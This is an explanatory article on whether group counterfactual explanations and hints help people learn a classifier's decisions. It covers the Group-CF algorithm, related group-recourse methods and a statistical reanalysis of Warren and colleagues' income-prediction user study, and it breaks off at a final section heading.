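# Hint-style explanations for classifier outputs and whether they help people learn a model's behaviour

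## Hints, feedback and the test of what people have learned

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a few classes, such as "accept" or "refuse" for a loan applicant, or "healthy" or "about to fall ill" for a cow. Many classifiers are made by machine learning, in which a program fits the classifier to thousands of past examples and nobody writes down the rule it follows. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such programs understandable, have devised messages to go with a classifier's decisions. Some explain a single decision. Others, called hints, briefly point to a pattern in the decisions without giving the whole rule. In many experiments on whether these messages help people understand a classifier, a person guesses what the classifier will decide, sees the actual decision, and goes on to another case.

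One such task comes from *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023), the study that tested a hint about groups. A learner reads a short description of a person, say Tom, that gives his age, his education, his 43 working hours a week and a few other facts. The learner then says whether Tom earns under or over $50,000 a year by clicking "under", "over" or "don't know". A second screen marks the classifier's answer with a green tick and a wrong choice with a red cross. If the answer is "under", the screen also explains that Tom would have earned over $50,000 if he had worked 50 hours a week instead of 43. (The explanations in the study changed two features at a time, such as hours and education, but this example changes one for simplicity.) The descriptions are based on records from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) dataset,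 an extract of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census.

Each fact about Tom that goes into the classifier is a feature. If there were only two features, say weekly hours and years of education, every person would be a point on a sheet of paper and the classifier would be a straight or curved line separating "under" from "over". That line is the decision boundary. With a dozen features nobody can draw the boundary, but it still separates "under" from "over". Anyone who knew the whole boundary could predict the classifier's decision for any person.

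The sentence about the 50 hours is a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to a case would have changed the classifier's decision. Here, 50 hours is the target value. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions, such as an applicant who learns that the bank refused her a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have lent at £45,000. In their definition, every other feature stays the same, and the ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible. They did not intend it to explain a classifier's inner workings. It is more like a second example placed close to the first, in which the classifier puts Tom under at 43 hours and an otherwise identical Tom over at 50. The boundary must lie somewhere between the two, but the learner cannot tell where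 unless 50 is the lowest number of hours that changes the decision.

### The ladder of feedback

A researcher can give the learner more or less after each guess. Arranged by how much they contain, the options form a ladder.

| Feedback | What the learner sees after guessing about Tom | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | The next case | Nothing about the classifier |
| Correctness feedback | "Under", with a tick or a cross | The side of the boundary on which Tom lies |
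| Correctness feedback and an explanation of this case | Also: with 50 hours instead of 43, Tom would have been "over" | A feature that matters for Tom, a direction, and a value across the boundary |
| The same with a group hint | Also: Tom is "part of a group of people with similar characteristics" | A reason to treat Tom and some other cases together |
| A stated rule | For example: graduates who work 50 hours or more come out "over" | The decision for a whole range of cases, including unseen ones |

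*The Impact of Emotional Feedback and Elaborated Feedback of a Pedagogical Agent*, a paper on on-screen tutors, describes a similar scheme used by education researchers. They distinguish telling pupils whether they were right from showing them the correct answer, and call anything richer, including hints, "elaborated feedback". In an under-or-over task, the first two give the same information, because a learner who chose "over" and is marked wrong knows that the answer was "under".

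Correctness feedback does not give the reason for the model's decision. Tom differs from the previous person in age, education, hours and more, and the word "under" does not show which of these made the difference. A counterfactual explanation singles out one or two features, but the others may still be relevant, because a different change might also have flipped the decision.

The group hint is peculiar because it adds no information about the boundary near Tom. With single counterfactuals, each person can have a different target value, such as 50 hours for Tom, 62 for Mary and 45 for Joe. A group counterfactual has the same target value for all three, so it would be 50 hours for Tom, who works 43, Mary, who works 40, and Joe, who works 22. An attentive learner could spot the repetition unaided. The hint prompts learners to look for it, but its wording leaves out both the other members of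 the group and the value they share, so learners still have to find the pattern. If the hint helps, it presumably does so by changing how people compare and remember the cases.

Stating a rule removes most of the discovery, so the learner only has to remember the rule and apply it. The hard part is writing the rule, because a sentence short enough to remember will usually fit a complicated classifier only in part. The coverage of a rule or explanation is the share of cases in a group for which it holds. A learner who faithfully applies a rule with 80% coverage will be wrong about the other 20% of cases.

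### A training phase and a test phase

In the training phase of a typical experiment, participants guess the classifier's output for dozens of cases and get feedback after each guess. In the test phase the cases are new and the feedback usually stops. The cases need to be new because people who remember the answers to old ones may have learned nothing about how the classifier works. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) used this design with an imaginary app called SafeLimit. Participants tried to predict whether the app would judge a person to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on five features (units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and a full or empty stomach).

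The usual score is forward simulation accuracy, the share of cases on which the person correctly predicts the classifier's decision. The idea goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which describes forward simulation as predicting a model's output "regardless of the true output". So if Tom earned $60,000 but the classifier put him under $50,000, the right answer is "under". The paper also describes a harder exercise, counterfactual simulation, in which the person has to work out what change to a case would lead to a different decision.

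In their version of forward simulation, people can see the explanation while they predict. Other researchers remove it before the test, which measures a different ability. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the explanation on the screen. Participants saw a wavy curve with a coloured band over the stretch that supposedly drove a simulated AI's choice between class A and class B. In 20 training trials, they saw the AI's answer after each guess. In 20 test trials, they still saw the band but were no longer shown the answer. The band marked where to look, but participants had to notice for themselves whether the curve there had a peak or a valley. A good score on such a test means that people can use an explanation while they have it.

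Testing people without the explanation measures what they have learned. Warren and colleagues, who used this kind of test in the SafeLimit study, give the example of a person with diabetes who relies on an app to estimate blood sugar. Ideally, that person's own estimates would also improve, and the improvement would show on a day when the app was unavailable.

There is also a practical reason to remove counterfactual explanations during the test. If the screen shows that Tom would have been "over" with longer hours, the learner can tell that he is "under" without knowing anything about the model. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring explanations by how well they help someone predict a model, leaves explanations out of the final phase because they would leak the label. Tests of counterfactual hints therefore tend to be tests of learning, which is the more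 demanding standard because a person may make good use of an explanation on the screen and retain nothing from it.

### What the score has to beat

Suppose that learners who read counterfactual explanations get 60% right early in training and 75% right in the test phase. The explanations may not have caused the improvement, because these learners also saw the right answer after every guess, and anyone who sees dozens of right answers will begin to notice that long hours and university degrees go with "over". To measure what the explanations add, a researcher needs a second group that sees the same cases and right answers without explanations. If that group also reaches 75%, the experiment provides no evidence that the explanations taught anything extra.

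The SafeLimit study had such a control group, whose participants read only that John was over the limit, while others read that he would have been under it if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead tested the same people twice, first after they had studied examples with the model's answers and again after they had reviewed the same examples with explanations added. This design needs fewer participants, but seeing the examples a second time could raise scores by itself. Researchers can refine the control further by giving that group a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but adds no information, so that everyone has something to read and the groups differ only in what they could learn from it.

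Participants' scores have to be compared with what they could get by guessing. When half the cases belong to each class, guessing would score about 50%, and Baer and colleagues measured their participants against that figure. The income task had a third button, "don't know", and Warren and colleagues took 33% as the chance level because random clicking would be right a third of the time. That baseline is lenient, because "don't know" is never the correct answer and a participant who always guesses one of the two classes will get about half right. Guessing can score even higher when the classes are uneven. For example, if three quarters of the cases were "under", a person could score 75% by pressing that button every time.

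Most adults already have some idea who earns more than whom, and they bring that knowledge to the first trial. The income study used census data partly for this reason, as a stand-in for settings where users have some expertise, such as farmers who receive predictions about their own cows. Baer and colleagues generated their curves artificially so that no participant could have relevant experience. Both choices are defensible, but in a familiar domain a high score may mostly reflect old knowledge. Only a comparison with the control group, or with the same people's first guesses, can show how much people have learned.

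### Learning the model or learning the domain

Prior knowledge raises a harder problem, because people already know about incomes, but the test measures what they know about a classifier. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defines the task decision boundary as a function *f* from each case *x* to its true class, and the model decision boundary as a function *g* from each case to the class that the model assigns. Model error is the set of cases where *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ. A person has an approximation of each function in mind. Their answers move closer to *f* as they learn the domain and closer to *g* as they learn the model.

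When the classifier is usually right, *f* and *g* nearly coincide, so a test barely distinguishes the two kinds of learning. For example, three people might each predict the classifier's decision for 100 cases. Ann knows everyone's true income but nothing about the classifier. Ben uses common sense and is right about 80% of people's incomes, and he is equally accurate on the cases the classifier gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Cara knows the classifier's rule exactly.

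| Cases the classifier got right | Ann's score | Ben's score | Cara's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 90 of 100 | 90 | 74 | 100 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

(Ben's 74 consists of 72 agreements on the 90 cases that the classifier got right, and 2 on the other 10, where he and the classifier make the same mistake.)

On the top row, we cannot tell Ann, who has never thought about the classifier, from Cara. The income study belongs on that row because all the cases in it were people whom the classifier had placed correctly. A rise in scores could therefore come from learning about the classifier, about American incomes in 1994, or both. Hase and Bansal designed their test for the bottom row. They balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

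Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) work through the arithmetic for intermediate scores in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Their predictors are language models standing in for people, but the same arithmetic applies to people. If the classifier is wrong on 50 of 100 cases, a predictor that always gives the true label scores 50%. A score of 70% requires matching the classifier on at least 20 of its 50 errors (40%), because the cases it got right can contribute at most 50 points. The paper therefore recommends over-sampling errors. Agreement on errors does not prove learning, however. A person and a classifier may both mistake a middle-aged manager who works long hours for a high earner, and the person need not have learned this from the classifier, so the correctness-only control is still necessary.

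What people ought to learn depends on their role. Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor mainly wants to get the diagnosis right, which depends on *f*, while an auditor checking whether a lender's program obeys the law needs to understand *g* and the errors. They argue that because an explanation comes from the model, it can improve someone's grasp of *g* directly, but can improve their grasp of *f* only when combined with what they already know about the subject.

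The wording of counterfactuals tends to blur the difference between what a classifier would predict and what would actually happen. "He would have earned over $50,000" sounds like a claim about Tom's prospects, but it has only been established that the classifier's output would have changed. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, illustrate this with deliberately silly examples. In one, the AI system would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had owned an office plant. That could be true of a classifier that had picked up a chance correlation, but it would be useless as career advice.

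### Reading a difference between groups

Most of these experiments put different people in the explanation and control groups, because someone who has already read the hints can't then serve as a control. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but one may by chance contain more people who know the job market. If 70 learners with a hint average 74% in the test phase and 70 without it average 70%, the four-point gap could come from the hint or from chance differences between the groups.

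Researchers usually judge this with a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the hint made no difference and the calculation's other assumptions were correct. With p = 0.20, a useless hint would produce a gap of four points or more, in either direction, in about one in five experiments. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

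People with statistical training commonly mistake a p-value for the probability that there is no effect, in this case that the hint is useless, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026). A small p-value also does not make an effect large or important. A large one does not show that there is no effect, because often the data just cannot distinguish between no effect and a range of real ones, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A researcher who wants to conclude that a difference is negligible has to test for that separately. Baer and colleagues did so by setting a margin in advance of ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 trials, and checking whether their data could rule out a larger loss.

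An easy test can also hide a real difference through a ceiling effect. If people in the control group already predict 36 of 40 cases correctly, even a perfect hint can add only four, and the groups will look alike even if one understands the model much better. The ceiling may be below 40 if some cases are ambiguous even to a person who applies the right rule. The income task was prone to this problem because its subject is familiar and every answer in it agrees with the facts. Warren and colleagues tried to make the answers less obvious by choosing cases close to the decision boundary, where the classifier only slightly favoured one class over the other.

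## How one counterfactual is made to explain a group of cases

The idea of giving several cases one explanation came out of work with dairy farmers. In *Predicting Illness for a Sustainable Dairy Agriculture*, Ryan, Guéret and colleagues (2021) used the records of more than 2,300 cows on seven Irish research farms to build a classifier that predicts whether a cow will develop mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, in the next seven days. Their system explained one cow at a time, using single counterfactuals that changed at most three features. Farmers and animal health experts advised on which features could be changed.

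The team then showed the system to focus groups of farmers. Warren and colleagues, two of whom had worked on it, report that farmers were likely to see predictions for several similar cows, for example five with white blood-cell counts of about 100 units, all classed as "ill". With a single counterfactual for each cow, the first would have been classed as healthy at a count of 19, the second at 74, and so on. The farmers thought one value for all five, say 54, would be much more informative, because they make many treatment decisions for the whole herd. Nobody had yet checked whether farmers would learn more from such explanations.

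### The Group-CF algorithm

Warren and colleagues' method, Group-CF, starts from one case and adds its nearest neighbours among the cases that the classifier puts in the same class. In the income study, each group had five people, one chosen at random and four neighbours. They were grouped by the classifier's output, not by what they actually earned. The researchers measured nearness by Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two cases differ. In its plain form, this measure treats a difference of one working hour the same as a difference of twenty, so Joe, who works 22 hours a week, can count as a neighbour of Tom, who works 43.

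The algorithm then generates one counterfactual for each of the five people. Any existing method would work, and Warren and colleagues chose a version of DiCE, a popular open-source program, that searches by random sampling. The algorithm uses these counterfactuals only as a guide to which features matter. It counts how often each feature changes and records whether its value went up or down. In Tom's group, weekly hours and education change most often.

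The algorithm takes its target values in pairs, such as 50 hours and a bachelor's degree, from people in the opposite class, meaning those in the training data who earn over $50,000. Warren and colleagues suggest sampling only from people whose values lie in the right direction, and they found that typical members of the class worked well as sources. Because each pair belongs to a real person, the algorithm avoids combinations of hours and education that don't occur. But once a pair is put into Joe's record alongside his own age, occupation and marital status, the result may not resemble anyone in the census.

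Finally, the algorithm substitutes each pair into all five records, runs the classifier on the altered records, and counts how many decisions flip. The pair with the highest coverage becomes the group counterfactual. To see how this works with hours alone, suppose that the classifier would switch to "over" at 47 hours for Tom, 49 for Mary and 44 for Joe. (These three numbers are invented.)

| Candidate value | Tom | Mary | Joe | Coverage |
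|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hours | under | under | over | 1 of 3 |
| 48 hours | over | under | over | 2 of 3 |
| 50 hours | over | over | over | 3 of 3 |
| 60 hours | over | over | over | 3 of 3 |

The best possible value would be 49, but the algorithm can find it only if somebody in the sample works 49 hours. The values 50 and 60 tie on coverage, and the published procedure could return either because it selects by coverage alone and has no rule for preferring the smaller change. A learner shown 60 would have a much poorer clue to where the decisions change than one shown 50.

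Some groups may have no good shared value. For their experiment, Warren and colleagues kept a set of five people only if the algorithm found a group counterfactual for it. The participants therefore saw only cases where the method works, whereas a farmer using it every day would also have groups of cows for which it fails.

### What a learner can work out about the boundary

As before, the single counterfactuals move Tom from 43 hours to 50, Mary from 40 to 62 and Joe from 22 to 45, and the group counterfactual moves all three to 50. Suppose for now that the same threshold *t* applies to all three, and the classifier outputs "over" for anyone who works at least *t* hours. How closely can a learner locate *t*?

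The classifier labels Tom "under" at 43 hours, so *t* must be above 43. Among the single counterfactuals, the lowest value that produces "over" is Joe's 45, so 43 < *t* ≤ 45, and the threshold in whole hours is 44 or 45. The group version gives the same lower limit, but its only value that produces "over" is 50, so 43 < *t* ≤ 50, which leaves seven possible whole-hour thresholds. If *t* is 45, a learner who takes it to be 50 will be wrong about everyone who works between 45 and 49 hours.

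On the other hand, the learner with the group version has one target value to remember instead of three. To benefit from the single counterfactuals, she would have to notice that only two of the six numbers matter (Tom's actual hours and Joe's target value). I doubt many people would do this while clicking through dozens of cases.

The single set's precision is also partly luck. If the search had given Joe a target of 55 instead of 45, the lowest value on the "over" side would have been Tom's 50, and the two versions would have located the threshold equally well.

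A real classifier may not have one threshold for everybody. Even a simple classifier that adds up points for each feature has no single hours threshold, because a person with more points for education needs fewer hours to reach the total. The classifier in the income study combined many small decision trees, so the effect of extra hours could also depend on a person's age or occupation. With the invented thresholds in the table above, a learner who deduced from the single counterfactuals that *t* is 44 or 45 would be wrong about Tom and Mary. She would predict "over" for Tom at 46 hours, but the classifier would output "under". The group value is safer here, because the algorithm has checked that 50 hours is enough for all three.

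That check covers only the members of the group. A sixth person much like Tom might need 52 hours, and Group-CF does not test for this, although learners have to judge new people in a test phase. *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses the same weakness in other group methods. It describes a way to learn a mapping from group members to their counterfactuals, which also supplies a counterfactual for a new member without another search. But the target value can differ between people, so a learner may no longer have a single number to remember.

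The study's explanations also changed education, which further weakens the case for the single counterfactuals. Joe's single counterfactual combined 45 hours with a doctorate, while his group counterfactual combined 50 hours with a bachelor's degree. The single counterfactual therefore doesn't show what would happen to Joe at 45 hours with a lower degree, and a learner can't directly compare its hours with those in someone else's explanation. The group counterfactual uses the same education target for everyone, so the learner can at least conclude that 50 hours and a bachelor's degree are enough for these people.

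In the hours example, the shared value requires 45 extra hours in total (7 for Tom, 10 for Mary and 28 for Joe), fewer than the 52 required by the single counterfactuals (7, 22 and 23). Across the 40 training cases, Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in distance between the two kinds. A shared value need not require larger changes than values tailored to each person, because a random search finds changes that work but not necessarily the smallest ones. With the invented thresholds, the smallest changes would take Tom to 47 hours, Mary to 49 and Joe to 44, and would show exactly where each person's decision flips. The study used looser single counterfactuals than these, so its results may not apply to single counterfactuals that are as close as possible to the original case.

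### Other methods for many cases

Group-CF gives everyone in a group the same target value. Another option is to change everyone's value by the same amount, which *A Two-Stage Algorithm for Cost-Efficient Multi-instance Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Gregoriades, 2024) does for numerical features. With the invented thresholds, Tom needs 4 more hours a week, Mary 9 and Joe 22, so the smallest increase that works for all three is 22 hours, which would leave Tom working 65. A shared change makes more sense for a company that wants to know what single measure, such as a pay rise, would stop many employees from leaving.

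Their method also finds the groups. It computes a single counterfactual for every case and then groups cases whose counterfactuals point in similar directions, for example all those that need more hours and more education. They group cases this way because they prove that, for linear classifiers, if the single counterfactuals all point in exactly the same direction, one shared change will work for everyone and will be no larger than the largest individual change. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate changes at random and keeps the best, then looks for a small change that flips as many decisions in the group as possible. Members of such a group need similar changes but may otherwise have little in common, so the income study's hint about "similar characteristics" could be false of them.

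Artelt and Gregoriades compared their search with Group-CF on data about employees who might quit and applicants to law school. When each method had to find one explanation for all the negatively classified cases in the test data, Group-CF flipped 37% of the decisions about employees and 6% of those about applicants, while theirs flipped 98% and 100%. The comparison puts Group-CF at a disadvantage, because Warren and colleagues designed it for five close neighbours. Group-CF also almost always changed every available feature in these runs, unlike in the income study. The newer method had to change many features too to achieve its high coverage. Even after grouping the cases, it changed 55% of the features in the employee data, or about 19 of 35, which is far too many for a hint.

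*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) relaxes the requirement further. The cases share only a direction of change, and the amount varies. In the hours example, everyone would need more hours, but Joe would need many more than Tom.

Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024), in *Mathematical optimization modelling for group counterfactual explanations*, treat all group counterfactuals as one kind of optimisation problem, in which the total change is minimised while each counterfactual keeps at least a chosen probability of belonging to the desired class. They compare it to deciding where to build warehouses so that every customer is close to one. A single counterfactual can serve as a benchmark for every case, or the solver can choose several and assign each case to one of them. Cases can also keep their own counterfactuals while sharing the features that change. For ten houses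 that a classifier had not rated as expensive, separate explanations changed five different features in total. With a penalty for each feature changed anywhere in the group, they changed only two. This might help a learner, who would have fewer features to watch, although the target values still varied.

Other methods summarise how a classifier treats a whole population. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, which produces a short list of if-then rules for recourse, meaning ways for people to reverse an unfavourable decision. An outer rule defines a subgroup, such as foreign workers, and the rules inside it give the changes that should turn a refusal into an acceptance. The algorithm balances the number of people covered, the number for whom the changes work, and the difficulty of the changes, within limits on the length of the list. On a German credit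 dataset, the rules worked for 78% of the people with unfavourable decisions when the classifier was a neural network, but for only 40% when it was a random forest.

*Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree to divide people into groups and assigns one action to each group, so that nobody receives conflicting recommendations. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) also uses trees, but computes all the best compromises between the cost of the actions and the number of people for whom they fail. Keeping only the best compromises in the table of hours would leave 45, 48 and 50, since each flips more decisions than the one before at a higher cost. It would rule out 60, which has a higher cost than 50 but flips no more decisions. Group-CF has no such rule for breaking the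 tie between 50 and 60.

| Method | What it optimises | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Coverage of a small group of similar cases | People who see many decisions, such as farmers or bank clerks |
| Artelt and Gregoriades | Decisions flipped and size of the shared change | Managers who act on many customers or employees at once |
| Carrizosa and colleagues | Total cost of change at a required probability | Organisations that want benchmarks for a group |
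| Rawal and Lakkaraju | Correctness, coverage and cost, with a limit on length | Decision-makers who vet a classifier before its use |
| Chatzis and colleagues | Cost of actions against number of failures | Auditors who compare subgroups |

Warren and colleagues tested Group-CF on people who had to predict a classifier's decisions. Kanamori and colleagues, Ley and colleagues, and Rawal and Lakkaraju also report user studies. Rawal and Lakkaraju's participants had to detect bias. Artelt and Gregoriades, and Carrizosa and colleagues, evaluated their methods only with computational experiments.

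Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others, and asked 21 participants whether it was biased. Of those who saw the AReS rules, 90% noticed the bias, compared with two of the ten who saw averages of individual explanations. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the biased model was itself a list of if-then rules in the AReS format, which gave AReS an advantage. In a follow-up with 36 more people, 88.9% of those who saw AReS rules noticed the bias in a neural network, compared with 44.4% of those who saw averages. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, 88.9% of both groups noticed it.

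## The experiment that added a group hint to the feedback

Warren and colleagues built an algorithm that could give five people the same explanation, then tested whether the shared explanation helped people predict the classifier's decisions. They predicted that people would score higher in the test phase than in training, whatever kind of counterfactual they had read. They also expected people who read group counterfactuals to score higher than those who read single ones, and a hint about the grouping to raise scores further. Finally, they expected group counterfactuals to make people more confident in their answers, more satisfied with the explanations and more trusting of the system.

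Warren and colleagues presented the results at a workshop in Macao in August 2023. The same four researchers published a conference paper on the subject a year later, *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024). The statistics below come from the 2023 version, and any revised figures in the 2024 paper would supersede them. Later papers on algorithms, such as *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* and *DISCOVER* (2026), cite the 2024 paper for its method, not as evidence about learning. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers five other experiments, each with 127 to 313 participants, so it does not test the hint again.

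### What the participants did

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that finds paid volunteers for research. They left out 19 who failed more than one attention or memory check, and analysed the answers of 207. These were native English speakers from six countries, aged 18 to 76, and each received £2.50. The researchers allocated them to three conditions in a fixed order, presumably by rotation:

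- 68 people read single counterfactuals (CF-Single).
- 70 people read group counterfactuals (CF-Group).
- 69 people read the same group counterfactuals with a hint (CF-Group-Hint).

On one screen in the hint condition, the classifier predicts that a man called Tim earns over $50,000. The text begins "Tim is part of a group of people with similar characteristics", then states that with a high-school education and 36 working hours a week, "they would have earned Under $50k". The word "they" could mean Tim or the whole group, so a reader might think the same changes would move everyone in the group under $50,000.

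The training phase had 40 cases, made up of eight sets of five similar people. The classifier had put four of the sets under $50,000 and four over, so half the explanations described a rise in income and half, like Tim's, a fall. The computer shuffled all 40 cases afresh for each participant, so the sets were not shown as groups. On average, about six people from other sets came between one member of a set and the next.

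The test phase had 40 new people, again half under and half over. Participants received no feedback or explanations, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each guess. At the end they filled in two eight-question questionnaires, one about their satisfaction with the explanations and one about their trust in the system.

The classifier was correct for 87.4% of people overall, and for all 80 people in the experiment. For each of the 80, its probabilities for the two classes were within 15 percentage points of each other, for example 57% for "over" and 43% for "under".

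This experiment was more careful than most in its field. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 tested them with users and only 7% compared rival methods. Many of those user tests had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics. Warren and colleagues calculated in advance how many participants they needed, matched the two kinds of counterfactual for size, and posted their data online.

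### Accuracy in the three conditions

| | Single counterfactuals | Group counterfactuals | Group counterfactuals with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 79.7% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Test accuracy | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Average gain, in points | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction, sum of eight ratings | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust, sum of eight ratings | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

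(The training figures for each condition are the published test accuracy minus the published gain.)

People who had read single counterfactuals predicted 32.6 of 40 test cases correctly on average. Those who had read group counterfactuals averaged 33.6, and those who had also read the hint averaged 33.3. Both group conditions were ahead of the single condition by one case or less. The hint was supposed to raise accuracy above that of group counterfactuals alone, but the average with the hint was slightly lower.

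Warren and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on these scores, which compares the differences between conditions with the differences among people in the same condition. The resulting ratio, F, tends to be around 1 if the conditions have no effect, and a much larger value is evidence that they differ. For the type of explanation, F was 0.17 and p was 0.84.

That figure combines the training and test phases, so it is a crude measure of learning. The interaction between explanation and phase is a better guide because it tests whether people in some conditions improved more than people in others (F = 1.61, p = 0.20). Comparing the test scores alone, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives an F of about 1.02 and a p of about 0.36. None of the three analyses provides good evidence that the type of explanation mattered.

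The results don't show that the hint made no difference either. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the hint condition's advantage is about −2 to +5 percentage points over the single condition, and about −4 to +2 over the group condition without a hint. The second comparison isolates the effect of the hint. With the hint, people might have answered one more question in 40 correctly, or one fewer.

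People who read group counterfactuals without the hint improved by 3.0 points more than people who read single counterfactuals. This is the comparison most favourable to group counterfactuals, but the researchers did not test it separately. A simple test of the difference gives a p of about 0.04, which misses the stricter threshold commonly used when the most promising of three comparisons is picked afterwards (0.05 divided by three, or about 0.017). The same test of the hint condition against the single condition gives a p of about 0.40, so any sign that group counterfactuals help is in the condition without the hint.

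The experiment was also too small to detect differences of this size reliably. The researchers chose 207 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a "medium" effect. Given the spread of scores they found, a medium effect would be a gap of about six points between the best and worst of three evenly spaced conditions, but the actual gap was 2.3 points. They would have needed roughly 1,300 people to have the same chance of detecting differences that small.

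### The trend test

Warren and colleagues nonetheless conclude that group counterfactuals produce "modest but definite improvements" in people's understanding. For the comparison between conditions, they base this conclusion on a different calculation, Page's trend test, which checks whether several conditions tend to fall in an order predicted in advance. The predicted order, from lowest to highest, was single counterfactuals, group counterfactuals, and group counterfactuals with a hint. The result was L = 500 with p = 0.013.

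The researchers do not say what they ranked, but it was probably the three conditions on each of the 40 test cases, because they report the number 40 with the result and ranking this way reproduces their p-value. For each case, the test ranks the conditions by the share of people who got it right, from 1 for the lowest share to 3 for the highest. It then multiplies the single condition's rank by 1, the group condition's by 2 and the hint condition's by 3, and adds the results.

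| Order on one test case, from lowest to highest | Score |
|---|---|
| Single, group, hint (as predicted) | 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 = 14 |
| Single, hint, group | 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×2 = 13 |
| Group, single, hint | 1×2 + 2×1 + 3×3 = 13 |
| Hint, single, group | 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×1 = 11 |
| Group, hint, single | 1×3 + 2×1 + 3×2 = 11 |
| Hint, group, single | 1×3 + 2×2 + 3×1 = 10 |

If all six orders are equally likely, the average score is 12 and the variance is 2. Over 40 cases, chance would give a total of about 480, with a variance of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.9. The observed total of 500 is 2.24 standard deviations higher. The probability of a total at least that high is 0.013, which is the published value.

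There are two problems with using this as evidence for the hint. One is visible in the table. Swapping the lower two conditions in the predicted order gives 13, and so does swapping the upper two. In fact, with three conditions, the position of the middle one makes no difference to the total except through the other two. If *S*, *G* and *H* are the sums of the ranks for the single, group and hint conditions, then

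*L* = *S* + 2*G* + 3*H* = 2(*S* + *G* + *H*) + (*H* − *S*).

The three ranks for each case add up to 6, so *S* + *G* + *H* is always 240 and *L* equals 480 + *H* − *S*. A total of 500 means that the hint condition ranked, on average, half a place higher per case than the single condition. It does not show whether the hint condition did better than the group condition without a hint. The test can be significant even if the hint does nothing or does slight harm, as long as group counterfactuals are better than single ones, so a significant result does not establish Warren and colleagues' claim that accuracy "progressively improved" from one condition to the next.

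The test also wrongly treats the 40 cases as separate evidence, although the same people answered all of them. If the hint is useless but the hint condition happens to include a few more people who know which jobs pay well, those people will do better on most of the cases, and the hint condition will rank higher on many of them. Adding another 40 cases would make the p-value even smaller, but it would add no new people, and the advantage would still be due to chance.

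A ranking by cases can help show that a difference between these participants would probably appear on other cases too. Concluding that the hint would help other people requires allowing for variation among people, as the analysis of variance does. With that variation taken into account, the 1.6-point difference in test scores between the hint and single conditions has a p of about 0.36. A statistical model that treats both the people and the cases as samples would be better than either method, and the researchers' posted data should be enough to fit one.

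### Confidence, satisfaction and trust

Using an analysis of variance, the researchers found no significant differences between conditions in confidence, satisfaction or trust, but Page's test showed significant trends in all three.

The analysis of satisfaction probably contains an error. The preprint gives exactly the same result for satisfaction as for confidence (F = 1.424, p = 0.243), which is very unlikely for two separate measures. The averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 2.90 for satisfaction (p ≈ 0.06) and about 1.29 for confidence (p ≈ 0.28), so the printed result doesn't quite fit confidence either. The F for trust, 1.496, agrees with the averages to the last digit. Most likely, someone copied a result into the wrong place. With the corrected figure, satisfaction would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

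The hint may have made people like the explanations more. Those who read it gave satisfaction ratings that summed to 28.5, against 25.8 for those who read the same group counterfactuals without it, a difference of about a third of a point per question. A direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.02, slightly above the stricter threshold of 0.017 for three possible comparisons. Without the hint, people rated group counterfactuals a little below single counterfactuals.

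The trend tests are weaker evidence here than they were for accuracy. For satisfaction (L = 105, p = 0.012) and trust (L = 108, p = 0.001), the researchers appear to have ranked the conditions on each of the eight questions. People who are satisfied with an explanation tend to rate it highly on most questions, so the eight questions are far from eight independent pieces of evidence. As before, the test compares only the hint and single conditions. The averages for trust rise in the predicted order, but those for confidence and satisfaction do not, because the group condition without a hint has the lowest average on both.

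People in the hint condition were slightly more confident but slightly less accurate than those who saw group counterfactuals without a hint, so the increases in satisfaction and confidence, if real, may be undesirable. The differences are too small and uncertain to establish that the hint makes people overconfident. They illustrate why researchers measure accuracy separately, since people can like a message without learning anything from it.

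### Why scores rose between training and test

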